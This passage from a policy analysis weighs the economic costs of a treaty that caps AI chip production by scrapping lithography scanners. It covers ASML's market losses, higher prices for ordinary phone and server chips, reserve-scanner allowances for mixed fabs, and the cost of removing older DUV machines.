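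A treaty should settle who repays such deposits, but it cannot compensate everyone who loses future business. ASML lost more than €60 billion in market value in two days after news that China was producing its own immersion scanners, according to Sterling. Investors would react far more strongly to a limit on world chip production. If a fund tried to cover losses in share prices, the price of the scanners would be a negligible part of the total.

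### The effect on ordinary chips

A limit on AI chips would initially free capacity for other products. In the example, the 24 surplus scanners could expose about 1.4 million wafers of phone and server processors a year. Scrapping them would remove that capacity. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says chipmakers expect demand to exceed supply through at least 2028, so buyers of phones and servers would bear part of the cost through higher prices, which would not be counted in any fund.

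How much they paid would depend on the allowance for ordinary chips. In the earlier example of a mixed fab, the owner processed 900,000 wafers of phone processors a year in addition to its permitted AI chips, and kept 24 scanners, including four in reserve. Production of phone processors could grow by 30 percent before every scanner was in use, and the fab would then have no spare if one broke down. At a moderate rate, that growth would take several years, about as long as ordering and installing more machines. A treaty could let an owner apply for another scanner once ordinary production had used half the reserve.

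Scrapping DUV scanners would affect far more people. These machines make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, as well as some layers of the most advanced chips, and China has been investing heavily in this older kind of production. A treaty that removed many of them to stop fabs from working around a shortage of EUV scanners could raise the price of chips unrelated to AI. Scrapping dry DUV machines, which cost €13 million to €27 million new, would be expensive and cause very little delay, because China can already build them.
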